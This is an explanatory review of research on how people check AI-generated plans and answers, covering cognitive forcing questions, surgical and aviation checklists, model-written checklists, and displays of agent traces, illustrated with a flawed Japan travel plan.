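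Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard in any case, as Skitka's attempt to teach students about it showed.

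## Do questions that force the reviewer to think reduce blind acceptance?

A cognitive forcing function is a part of an interface or procedure that makes someone think about something specific before going on, such as a question they must answer before the "approve" button works. It works while the person is making a decision, unlike lessons about automation bias, which are given beforehand.

The idea comes from medicine, where diagnostic errors often result from biased reasoning rather than a lack of knowledge. A doctor who settles on flu in the first minute may know about the rarer disease that fits the symptoms better. Forcing functions for doctors include checklists, a pause before committing to a diagnosis, and a requirement to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies in which such measures improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors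 about bias in advance.

A pause gives doctors time to use what they know, but laypeople may not have the relevant knowledge. For them, a forcing function has to prompt a check of the plan against their own request or make them suspicious enough to look something up.

### Making people wait, ask or answer first

Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people. For each photograph of a meal, participants chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice with an explanation, and it picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions.

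The researchers tried three forcing designs. In the first, participants had to click a button to see the advice. In the second, they answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the advice while seeing a message that the AI was processing the image. The researchers did not ask participants a question about the advice in any of these designs. For comparison, some other participants saw the advice immediately, and others had no AI.

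| First choice when the AI was wrong | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% |
| Chose another wrong ingredient | 27% | 26% |

With the forcing designs, fewer people followed the AI and more found the right ingredient. But people with no AI found it 49 percent of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

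Over all the questions, people chose the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57 percent) as when the advice appeared at once (56 percent). The AI was right on nine of every twelve questions, so these averages imply that correct choices on those nine fell from about 72 to 67 percent. If any departure from the advice counts as rejecting it, people became slightly better at telling good advice from bad (d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5) and readier to reject both (c fell from about 0.5 to 0.2). The gains and losses nearly cancelled out because good advice was three times as common as bad. Forcing would be worthwhile where following bad advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice.

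The results did not differ significantly between the three designs, so they give no reason to prefer answering first to simply waiting. Forcing also had a weaker effect on copying of the AI's complete answer, meaning both the ingredient and its replacement. When the AI was wrong, people copied its complete answer 26 percent of the time with forcing and 30 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

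### Who disliked it and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The ratings only modestly support this. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95, compared with 2.64), but they did not trust them or want to use them significantly less. The stronger evidence is that people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to like and trust the system less. This could be because they disliked the extra effort, or because they noticed the AI's mistakes and so had good reason to trust it less.

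The researchers also divided participants by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys demanding mental work. Forcing reduced the share who followed the AI's wrong first choice from 77 to 57 percent among high scorers and from 50 to 37 percent among low scorers, though the drop among low scorers was not statistically significant. The high scorers were also the ones who disliked the forcing designs.

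Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions could widen the gap between people who enjoy thinking hard and people who don't. The evidence for this is mixed. The share who found the right ingredient rose by similar amounts in both groups, from 8 to 29 percent among people who scored high on enjoying hard thinking and from 9 to 26 percent among low scorers. A significant result in one group but not the other does not prove that the groups differ.

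### Asking about the plan itself

Ghosh and colleagues designed forcing functions for plans. Their experiment used five writing tasks, three of which had flawed plans. Participants rated the AI's work, completed one of four activities, and then rated the work again.

| Condition | Participants | Activity before the final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | Pick at least one step and identify what the AI assumed when it wrote that step |
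| What-if | 50 | Pick the most critical step and describe what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions question, then the what-if question |
| No question | 60 | Click "Proceed" |

The assumptions question was multiple choice, with two suggested assumptions for each step and a space for the participant's own. For step 6 of the Japan plan, the hire car, the suggestions might be "The traveller may legally drive in Japan" and "Driving is the best way to see the lakes". A traveller who reads the first might look up whether it is true. For step 1, a suggestion such as "The traveller wants to fly home on 17 May" would contradict the request, so the traveller could catch that error without looking anything up.

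The traveller would probably answer the what-if question by choosing the flights as the most critical step and writing that there would be no trip without them. That answer is correct but reveals none of the plan's four faults. Even a traveller who chose the hire car could answer by describing the effect of losing it, without discovering why the hire desk might refuse them.

The assumptions question also has gaps, since it required participants to examine only one step. A traveller who opened one of the ten steps at random would have a one in ten chance of opening the one about the hire car. Participants opened more than one step on average, but they knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus.

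The suggested answers may have helped as much as the question did. GPT-4o wrote them, and some nearly revealed the error. In one task, the user asked for a council meeting summary with action items, but the plan had no step for them. One suggested assumption for the last step was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness." Anyone who remembered the request could see that this was wrong. In a real product, an AI that left driving permits out of a plan could easily leave them out again when listing the plan's assumptions.

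### Did the questions help?

Overreliance was lowest among people who answered the assumptions question and highest among those who answered the what-if question. The difference was statistically significant (χ² = 10.25, corrected p = 0.008), with an effect size (Cramér's V) of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. For two groups of nearly equal size, that corresponds to a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points, unless almost everyone or almost no one accepted the flawed plans.

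No group differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed", so the results don't establish Ghosh and colleagues' claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance". The assumptions question may have helped, the what-if question may have done harm, or both may have had small effects in opposite directions.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. It compared 135 judgements of flawed plans from the assumptions group with 180 from the control group, which had no question to answer. If the control group accepted about half of the flawed plans, the experiment would probably have missed a true reduction of ten percentage points.

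People who were asked the assumptions question changed their readiness rating more often than the control group did (V = 0.12), but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for differences between individuals.

### A model that reverses the ranking

Simple comparisons like these treat five answers from one person as if they came from five people, so Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounted for repeated answers, differences between tasks, and participants' thinking styles and experience with AI. The model estimates how often each group gave accurate feedback, which meant finding the error in a flawed plan or reporting no problem in a sound one.

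The model's results, as published, contradict the simple comparison. The odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were 0.45 times those in the control group (95 percent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75), so the question apparently made people much less accurate. The model's ranking of all four groups is the exact reverse of the raw ranking.

| Condition | Rank in raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy as published | Adjusted accuracy if the labels are reversed |
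|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| No question | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4 | 58% | 42% |

Ghosh and colleagues probably modeled the odds of an inaccurate answer, although their description says accurate. Adjusting for differences between people should not reverse the order of four similar groups. People's raw accuracy was also lower on flawed plans, but it is higher in the model. In the appendix, Ghosh and colleagues interpret the low odds as meaning that the assumptions question made people less likely to judge a plan incorrectly, which makes sense only if the odds are of a mistake.

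If so, the odds ratio for accurate feedback would be about 2.2 in favour of the assumptions question, which would be good evidence that the question beat the control. But other numbers are still inconsistent. The raw difference in accuracy between the assumptions and what-if groups was at most about 12 percentage points (V = 0.12), while the adjusted difference is 25 points in either direction. The paper also gives two very different p-values for the comparison between the assumptions and control groups, 0.002 and 0.33. The second includes a correction for comparing several groups, but that correction should raise 0.002 only to about 0.01.

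Whether the assumptions question helps or harms cannot be determined from the model without a corrected analysis or the original data. The safer conclusion from this experiment is that people did better with the assumptions question than with the what-if question, but neither was shown to be better than a plain button.

### What people found helpful

Participants rated the combination of both questions as more helpful than either question alone, although it did not significantly reduce overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that asking two questions in a row may have divided people's attention too much. They also report that people found the what-if question most helpful, but its ratings were not significantly higher than those for the assumptions question. The combination therefore shows the clearest mismatch between perceived and actual help.

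None of the questions significantly increased the overall workload that people reported. People found the assumptions question less mentally demanding than the combination, but not significantly less so than the what-if question.

The researchers also watched 12 other people think aloud while trying the assumptions question, the what-if question and the plain button. Only four read the plan first, while five went straight to the draft and three used the plan mainly for reference. Both questions led people back to plan steps they had skipped, and often to the source material. One person had skimmed the draft and didn't know where to start, but then noticed that a step relied on information nobody had supplied.

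This may be the most practical benefit of a question about a plan, because people can't catch an error in a step they haven't read. But when an agent shows only a plan, as most coding agents do before they start, a question might change people's behaviour less than it did in these interviews, because there is no draft to distract them from the plan.

Six of the 12 participants liked the assumptions question best, and four preferred the what-if question. Some found the questions a nuisance. One said the what-if question "interrupted my thought process", and another called the assumptions question "more annoying than helpful" when the AI's reasoning was already clear. Two participants would rather have no question in their everyday tools.

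### Hiding the answer

Another way to make people think is to give them the AI's argument without its conclusion. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested this with 400 online workers. They answered two difficult LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. One group received the usual advice, while another received advice that supported an answer without naming it or left out the last step of the calculation.

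When the advice was wrong, people who had to work out the answer were more likely to stick with their own. They also took much longer to process the advice, and they did not become significantly better at following good advice while ignoring bad. Bo and colleagues measured this with a ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = (share of good advice adopted) ÷ (share of bad advice adopted)

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. The ratio can rise just because people become more cautious. For example, someone with a d′ of 1 might follow 69 percent of good advice and 31 percent of bad advice, a ratio of 2.2. If they become more cautious but no better at judging advice, they might follow 50 percent of the good advice and 16 percent of the bad, a ratio of 3.1. Hiding the answer did not raise the ratio significantly, even though more caution alone can raise it.

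A simple disclaimer under every piece of advice, reminding people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem, did better. On the LSAT questions, the group that saw it followed less bad advice and more good advice, so caution alone cannot explain the improvement. The disclaimer did not have the same benefit for the jars. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, because people learn to ignore a warning that never changes. Each participant saw it only four times, whereas the students in Skitka's flight task saw the word "Verify" on every instruction and made just as many errors.

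None of the changes to the advice significantly improved people's final answers. On the LSAT questions, accuracy across all groups rose from 36 percent before the advice to 46 percent after it. It would have reached 62 percent if people had always chosen the right answer when either their own answer or the advice was correct. People's confidence was also an unreliable guide, because in some conditions it rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they decided correctly.

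### Thinking first, and having time to think

All of Bo and colleagues' participants answered before they saw any advice, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first helps. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) gives some evidence from essay writing. When people had plenty of time, those who worked alone first tended to write better essays than those who had a language model from the start, but the pattern reversed when time was short. A rushed user who has to think first may therefore do worse work.

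Answering first is also harder with a plan than with a meal or a multiple-choice question, because non-experts cannot write a correct plan of their own. They can still list the requirements any plan must meet, such as the dates and budget of the Japan trip, before seeing the AI's plan. Comparing the plan with this list would probably help them check the flight home, but not the rail pass or the permit.

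Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared an ordinary chatbot with six versions that each added an obstacle to short writing tasks. One version made users draft their own response before the chatbot replied. Another answered only with questions that challenged the user's thinking. A third showed its response for only 15 seconds at a time. All six made the 24 participants work harder, take longer and feel more ownership of the result, but the effects on memory varied. Chen and Gero did not measure whether people caught errors, and people can feel ownership of a text that contains them.

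Their observations still help explain why some obstacles fail. Extra effort could keep people involved when it went into forming or interpreting a response, but it got in the way when it went into satisfying the rule or operating the interface. For example, another of the six designs required travellers to hold down four keys to read a plan, which took effort but taught them nothing about the trains.

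Forcing functions may also make automation bias worse, according to work cited in *Who Does What?* (2026), which examines the roles people give language models in decisions. That work tested designs called "read first", "highlight" and "formulate" against false statements by language models. One possible reason is that completing a required exercise makes people feel that they have checked the answer, even if they haven't.

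*Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of questions that a chatbot asks before it answers, cites earlier evidence that people recognised flawed claims better when they had to answer questions designed to make them reason about an AI's response. It distinguishes these from clarifying questions about what the user wants. An assistant that asks whether a traveller prefers hotels or guesthouses may write a more suitable plan, but the traveller has not checked anything by answering.

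### Using forcing questions every day

These experiments were short. Participants spent about 15 minutes on Buçinca and colleagues' study and about an hour on the one by Ghosh and colleagues, where they answered questions about only five plans. Someone who approves dozens of plans a day might soon choose the first suggested assumption without reading it, just as people click through approval prompts. The assumptions question had no right or wrong answers, so participants could have answered it without thinking.

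Buçinca and colleagues therefore propose using forcing functions only when they are likely to improve the decision substantially, based partly on how uncertain the AI is. For a travel plan, the assistant might ask only about the steps in which it has the least confidence. This would save effort but miss errors the AI makes with high confidence. For example, if the assistant has high confidence in its mistaken claim that the rail pass covers every train, it will not ask the traveller about step 3.

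## Do checklists help people check a plan?

A checklist is a set of checks, written in advance, that a reviewer applies to every plan. For example, a traveller who uses one looks up the rail pass rule even if the AI stated it confidently.

Checklists let people recognise what to check instead of having to recall it. Few travellers would think of an international driving permit unprompted, but many would look into it if they read "Driving abroad: licence and permits". Pilots also have difficulty with recall. *Designing Flightdeck Procedures* (Feldman, Barshi and colleagues, 2017) summarises a study in which 16 airline pilots performed parts of five checklists for abnormal situations from memory. They made errors in identifying the failure, choosing the right checklist and carrying out its steps.

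A checklist also fixes the order of the checks, so a reviewer who is interrupted knows where to continue, and one who finds an odd hotel price does not forget to look at the flights. Most importantly for plans, it makes omissions visible. Nothing in the ten-step Japan plan shows that a step is missing, but a traveller who lists what a driving holiday needs and looks for a step to match each item will find that none covers the permit.

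This only works if the permit is on the list. An item such as "Is anything missing?" sends the reader back to recall.

### Two studies of the surgical checklist

The best-known evidence comes from operating theatres. The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three points. Before the anaesthetic, they confirm the patient's identity, the site of the operation and risks such as allergies. Just before the first incision, they introduce themselves and confirm the patient, site and procedure. Before the patient leaves the room, they count the instruments and discuss any concerns about recovery.

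Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, studied a checklist introduced in eight hospitals, in cities from London and Toronto to Ifakara in Tanzania. Complications fell by about a third and deaths by nearly half. Many health authorities then adopted the checklist, and Ontario made it mandatory. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared surgical outcomes in the three months before and after each hospital adopted it.

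| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds ratio for death was 0.91 (95 percent confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), where 1 means no change. The data are therefore compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of dying, but not with a fall close to the halving in the earlier study. A small benefit could still matter, because if the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 operations after adoption.

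### Why the results differ

Patients in Ontario were already at lower risk, which left less room for improvement. Both studies compared outcomes before and after the checklist was introduced, so other changes in the hospitals during that time could have affected the results. Defenders of the checklist add that three months is too short for hospitals to learn to use it well.

The explanation that matters most for AI plans is that staff may not have done the checks. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* summarises an editorial in which Dr. Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted that hospitals in the Ontario study had used the checklist as fully as they reported.

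Interviews support this doubt. Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 Canadian nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*. Most said that teams reviewed the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said that staff marked it complete when it was not. One surgeon said nurses tended to do this because a manager would otherwise ask why the operation had gone ahead. Another described "a lot of people that are just going through the motions". Some hospitals, in rewriting the list to suit their existing routines, had removed the points at which the whole team was supposed to talk.

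Only 22 of the 607 physicians whom Gagliardi and colleagues invited took part, and those with complaints may have been more eager to talk. However, Gagliardi and colleagues also cite several studies in which the checklist was recorded as used far more often than observers saw it used. They also cite a review of 20 studies in which hospitals that used the checklist more faithfully were more likely to reduce complications. Those hospitals may be better run in other ways, so this does not prove that the checklist caused the improvement.

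Later results are just as mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study of 6,935 operations in seven specialties. In that study, wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 percent, but the overall infection rate barely changed. Because the study covered seven specialties, one large drop could be due to chance.

The most favourable large study comes from Scotland. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, Ramsay and colleagues linked the checklist to a 36.6 percent relative fall in deaths after surgery. They found no similar improvement among patients who did not have surgery, so a general rise in the quality of care is a less likely explanation. But Scottish hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and other parts of that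 programme may have contributed to the fall.

A checklist is probably less useful to a traveller reviewing a plan than to a surgical team, for two reasons. First, the surgical checklist is meant to improve both consistency and communication within the team, and a traveller usually has no team. Second, surgeons can answer the questions on their list by looking at the patient, the notes or the instrument tray, while a layperson who reads "Are the transport rules correct?" knows what to check but not the answer.

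Reviewing a plan may have more in common with diagnosis, for which some physicians have also proposed checklists. They suggested that hospitals develop and evaluate the idea, so their proposal doesn't prove that such checklists work.

### When the checklist does the checking

Airlines have used checklists for much longer than hospitals, and pilots still misuse them. Degani and Wiener, in *Cockpit Checklists*, note that accident investigators often name improper use or non-use of a checklist as a major contributing factor. Manufacturers responded with electronic checklists, which track skipped items. Boorman (2001), in *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists*, analysed two decades of accidents for Boeing and found that electronic checklists reduce or eliminate several types of error made with paper ones. They catch a skipped line, for example, but not a crew's failure to open any checklist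 for a whole phase of flight. An optional checklist in an AI product would have the same gap, since the users who most need it may never open it.

In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) gave crews in a simulated engine shutdown either a paper checklist or one of two electronic ones. They also compared crews who worked from the checklist with crews who performed the steps from memory. They concluded that making the procedure more automatic discourages crews from gathering information and may lead to dangerous errors. Memorised steps can have this effect, and so can a checklist that encourages crews to rely on its display of the aircraft's state instead of looking at the aircraft's systems.

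Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives figures from an unnamed study. In that study, 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, which the magazine treats as an error, compared with 75 percent of crews with equipment that sensed the aircraft's state automatically. The article gives too few details to show how much of the gap was due to the checklist.

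An AI assistant could easily reproduce this problem. If the Japan plan came with green ticks beside "dates match", "within budget" and "rules checked", the traveller would have less reason to open a calendar or a calculator. If the assistant had filled in the ticks from its own plan, any mistakes in the plan would carry over into the checklist and look more official there.

Even a checklist that people complete themselves can become automatic. Feldman and colleagues summarise three experiments by Barshi and Healy (1993), in which people proofread multiplication problems as a stand-in for a spoken checklist. People found significantly more errors when the order of the problems varied from set to set than when it stayed the same. Alerts that interrupted the routine also helped. So a fixed order stops people skipping checks, but it can also make them less attentive to each one. This matters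 more for someone who approves plans every day than for someone who books one holiday a year.

### Few tests with AI output

Few studies have directly tested whether checklists help laypeople find errors in AI output. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of tools for judging whether an AI's answer is true, notes that few user studies have compared such tools. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) tabulates experiments on how people respond to AI errors. The aids in those experiments include explanations, sources and general disclaimers. The tools most similar to a checklist are forcing questions and displays that list a task's requirements, but neither takes the reviewer through a fixed set of checks.

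Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources. These are self-reports, and someone who says they check "sometimes" may have checked only once.

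The respondents also marked which parts of some sample messages they found helpful. They disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes and responded better to advice to check the results. This is encouraging for checklists, which tell people what to check, but liking advice is weak evidence that it works. Being told to verify did not help the students in Skitka's flight task. A checklist gives more specific directions, and an experiment with planted errors could show whether that is enough to help people find mistakes.

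### Checklists written by a language model

A fixed checklist cannot cover every request, so a developer might have a language model write one for each task. Researchers already do this to evaluate AI output. The model turns a request into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the plan end on 16 May?" Usually a second model, rather than a person, answers the questions and gives an overall verdict. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software library for this purpose, sorts the ways of generating these checklists into five types. Some give the model only the request, and others also give it a reference answer.

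The quality of these checklists varies. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write nearly 23,000 checklist items by six methods, including one in which the model criticised and revised its own list. Eight AI models then judged answers with and without the lists, and the researchers compared the models' judgments with people's.

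The checklists helped the AI judges more when they chose the better of two answers than when they scored each answer from 1 to 5. Six of the eight judges were worst at choosing when they had no checklist. Using a checklist only where a judge had been inconsistent led to a statistically significant improvement in choosing for 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist-writing method, but in scoring for none of them. No method was consistently best.

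Furuhashi and colleagues also found that many items that did not help the AI judges agree with people overlapped with items that people had written. An item may therefore be sensible even if it does not improve agreement. But the experiment cannot show whether the checklists would help a layperson, because it tested AI judges, and people may get bored or tick boxes just to please a manager.

One of the methods could generate a checklist that misleads a layperson. It prompts the model to consider possible answers when writing the items, which can lead to items such as "Does the response state that Mount Everest's height is 8,849m?" This is useful if the model has the fact right. But if the model has the rail pass rule wrong, it might write, "Does the plan include a rail pass that covers every bullet train?" The traveller would look at step 3 and tick yes. An item that requires the official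 rule would be safer, because the traveller would have to get the answer from somewhere other than the model.

Omissions are harder to guard against, because the model may leave the same item out of both the plan and the checklist. Suppose each document omits a necessary item with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between the two omissions. The chance that both omit it is

P(both omit) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

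If the plan and the checklist each have a 20 percent chance (p) of omitting an item, and the omissions are independent (ρ = 0), both documents omit it 4 percent of the time. If the correlation between omissions (ρ) is 0.5, both omit it 12 percent of the time. If ρ is 1, the figure is 20 percent, and the checklist never reveals an omission from the plan. These numbers are invented, and the true correlation will depend on the model and the task. It is probably well above zero when one model writes both documents, because the same gap in its knowledge can cause both omissions.

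If the model writes the checklist from the request alone, before it writes the plan, the two should be less likely to share omissions, since the list cannot be based on the plan. The list would still lack anything the model doesn't know. A list from another source, such as a government's advice for drivers abroad, would be more likely to mention the permit.

### A checklist for the Japan plan

The following checklist is an untested illustration. It contains six checks that a traveller could apply to the Japan plan before paying.

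1. Request: write down everything you asked for, then find the step that provides it.
2. Sums: add up the prices yourself and write down the total.
3. Dates: mark the first and last day you asked for on a calendar, then enter every booking.
4. Rules: for each rule that the plan relies on, find the official source and read the exceptions.
5. No way back: mark every step that you could not undo, and finish the other checks before you approve it.
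6. Missing items: for each step, write down what ticket, document or permission you would need, and look it up if you are unsure.

The table shows which of the four faults each check would expose if the traveller did it properly.

| Check | Flight home a day late | Costs over budget | Wrong rail pass rule | Missing driving permit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sums | No | Yes | No | No |
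| Dates | Yes | No | No | No |
| Rules | No | No | Yes | No |
| No way back | No | No | No | No |
| Missing items | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |

Small differences in a checklist's wording can affect whether it reveals a fault. The hotel dates in the plan match the late flight, so a traveller who entered only the bookings on the calendar would find nothing wrong. The traveller finds the fault by marking 16 May first. Similarly, comparing the plan with the request does not reveal the overspend, because the printed total is within the budget.

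The rules check cannot reveal the missing permit, because the plan makes no claim about driving licences. The check for missing items might reveal it, but a traveller who assumes an American licence is valid in Japan will write "driving licence" beside step 6 and move on. That check could reveal the Nozomi charge if the traveller looks up which tickets the train requires.

The checklist includes marking the steps that cannot be undone because the traveller pays for everything in step 10, and faults found after that cost more to fix. Marking these steps exposes none of the faults, but it helps the traveller decide where to spend time. Adding up ten prices takes a minute, but looking up every rule could take an evening, so the traveller should start the slow checks with the bookings that are expensive and hard to cancel.

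For several items, the traveller writes something down instead of ticking a box. The Canadian interviews suggest that people readily tick boxes for checks they have not done. It is harder to write down a total without doing the sum, although a traveller in a hurry could still copy the printed total.

The table makes the checklist look better than it would be in use, because its author already knew the four faults. The six checks could miss a museum that closes on the day of the visit, since opening hours are neither a rule nor a missing document. Adding a line about opening hours would fix that, and adding one about driving permits would bring the "perhaps" in the last column close to a "yes". But each addition makes the list longer for every traveller, including those who are not hiring a car. Harvard School of Public Health's *Hospital Sites Demonstrate Surgical Safety Checklist Drops Deaths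 and Complications* quotes advice that checklists must be short, extremely simple and "carefully tested in the real world". Testing this one would mean giving laypeople sound and flawed plans for trips its author had never seen, and comparing the hit and false-alarm rates of people who had the list with those of people who did not.

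## Which ways of displaying a plan make errors easier to find?

With a checklist, people know what to check but still have to find the evidence themselves. A display can save them some of that work by putting the evidence next to the claim. In experiments with mazes, this clearly reduced the number of wrong answers people accepted. When people checked the work of AI agents, the gains were smaller and less certain, and one display made people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

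### Making a check cheaper than redoing the work

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five maze experiments with 731 online workers. People had to find which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was normally right 80 percent of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

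Highlighting the route led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, but made no clear difference in small and medium-sized ones. Following a highlighted route is much quicker than searching for a way out of a large maze, whereas a small maze takes about as long to solve as to check.

The form of the explanation also mattered. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") contained the same information as the highlighted line, but it did no better than having no explanation, because people had to trace it onto the maze themselves. In another version, the line turned blue where it passed through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. It would be hard to copy in a real product because the software needed the locations of the walls to colour the line. An assistant that could detect that its claim about the rail pass was wrong could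 correct the plan instead of marking the error.

People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents, much as they would if they were weighing the effort of checking against the bonus they could lose. This suggests that overreliance is partly a choice, at least in a task where everything needed for the check is on the screen.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where the explanation made verification possible, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld classified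 the explanations themselves when the results were already public, which could have influenced their classifications.

An honest account of the AI's reasoning can be useless by this standard. The assistant may have chosen the rail pass in the Japan plan because "this pass suits visitors who take many trains", but that reason doesn't help the traveller check whether the pass covers the Nozomi. Showing the railway's rule beside step 3 would. If such evidence cut the time needed to check the plan from half an hour to ten minutes, the cost of checking would fall from $12 to $4, and a check that saves $9 on average would then be worth making.

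A display needs to show more evidence for some claims than for others. Fok and Weld imagine asking which of a maze's three exits is nearest. They expect a route to one exit to be little help, because people would need the shortest routes to all three to check the answer. Similarly, a screenshot of a $1,200 flight confirms the price but not that the flight is the cheapest. People also need to know what a correct answer looks like, which limits how much any display can help a layperson.

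### Errors in a full record

Many agents show a trace that records nearly everything they do. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested whether these traces help people find errors. The 12 participants used the web agent Magentic-UI to order a pizza, list tuna recipes and price aquarium passes at the same time.

Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine for the pizza task, five of ten for the recipes task and ten of twelve for the aquarium task. In one pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three added items, but the basket had gained only two. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

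Nine of the 12 participants found the record too long, repetitive or hard to follow. It often contained the evidence they needed, but checking still took a lot of effort because that evidence was hard to find.

### Three shorter displays

The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand and tested them on 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation display justified the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. For a museum membership, for example, one assumption might be that the family would bring no guests.

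People recognized 65 percent of the wrong answers as wrong with the specification, 52 percent with the citations and 39 percent with the flowchart. They also accepted all the right answers with the specification, so they were not just more suspicious. With the usual correction for perfect scores, d′, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was about 2.1 for the specification and 0.9 for each of the others. But people spent about 525 seconds per answer with the specification, compared with 390 with the other two.

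This is weak evidence that the specification was better. Each display came with its own three tasks, so the specification may just have had the easiest ones. Only one of the three answers for each display was right, so each display's false-alarm rate is based on 12 judgements.

Participants slightly preferred the specification overall, but they ranked the full record first for helping them check an answer. Some found the specification hard to connect to what the agent had done, and one said the "context is very torn apart". They went back to the full record eight times while using the specification, compared with four times while using the flowchart and twice while using the citations.

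### Why a reasonable process misleads people

Six of the 12 participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

The trouble is that right and wrong answers can come from nearly identical processes. An agent that opens the correct website and reads the wrong price produces almost the same flowchart as one that reads the right price. Suppose an agent is right half the time, and its process looks reasonable in 95 percent of the runs that end in a right answer and 85 percent of those that end in a wrong one. The chance that an answer is right, given a reasonable-looking process, is

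0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53 percent

People learn almost nothing about whether an answer is right from a process that looks normal. An odd-looking process is much better evidence, because only 25 percent of answers reached that way would be right (0.05 ÷ 0.20). A flowchart is therefore more useful for finding reasons to reject an answer than for confirming one. Participants found some errors this way. One noticed that the agent had skipped a required check of whether a reviewer had a child.

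Supporting evidence can mislead people in a similar way. Four participants justified accepting a wrong answer by pointing to the evidence on the screen. Citations don't show what the agent failed to look for. One participant complained that citations made people follow the agent's path when other sources might have contained different information.

Approving a plan before the agent starts is even harder, because there is no result to check, only the planned steps.

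### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full record. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it highlighted the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants, also employees of a large technology firm, judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, using this display for four and the ordinary record for the other four.

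The table gives the difference between the displays as Hedges' g, which measures it in standard deviations and corrects for small samples.

| Average result | Ordinary record | Combined display | g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
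| Confidence when people missed an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the combined display, but they were also more confident when they missed one. The increase in confidence is the only difference in the table whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does.

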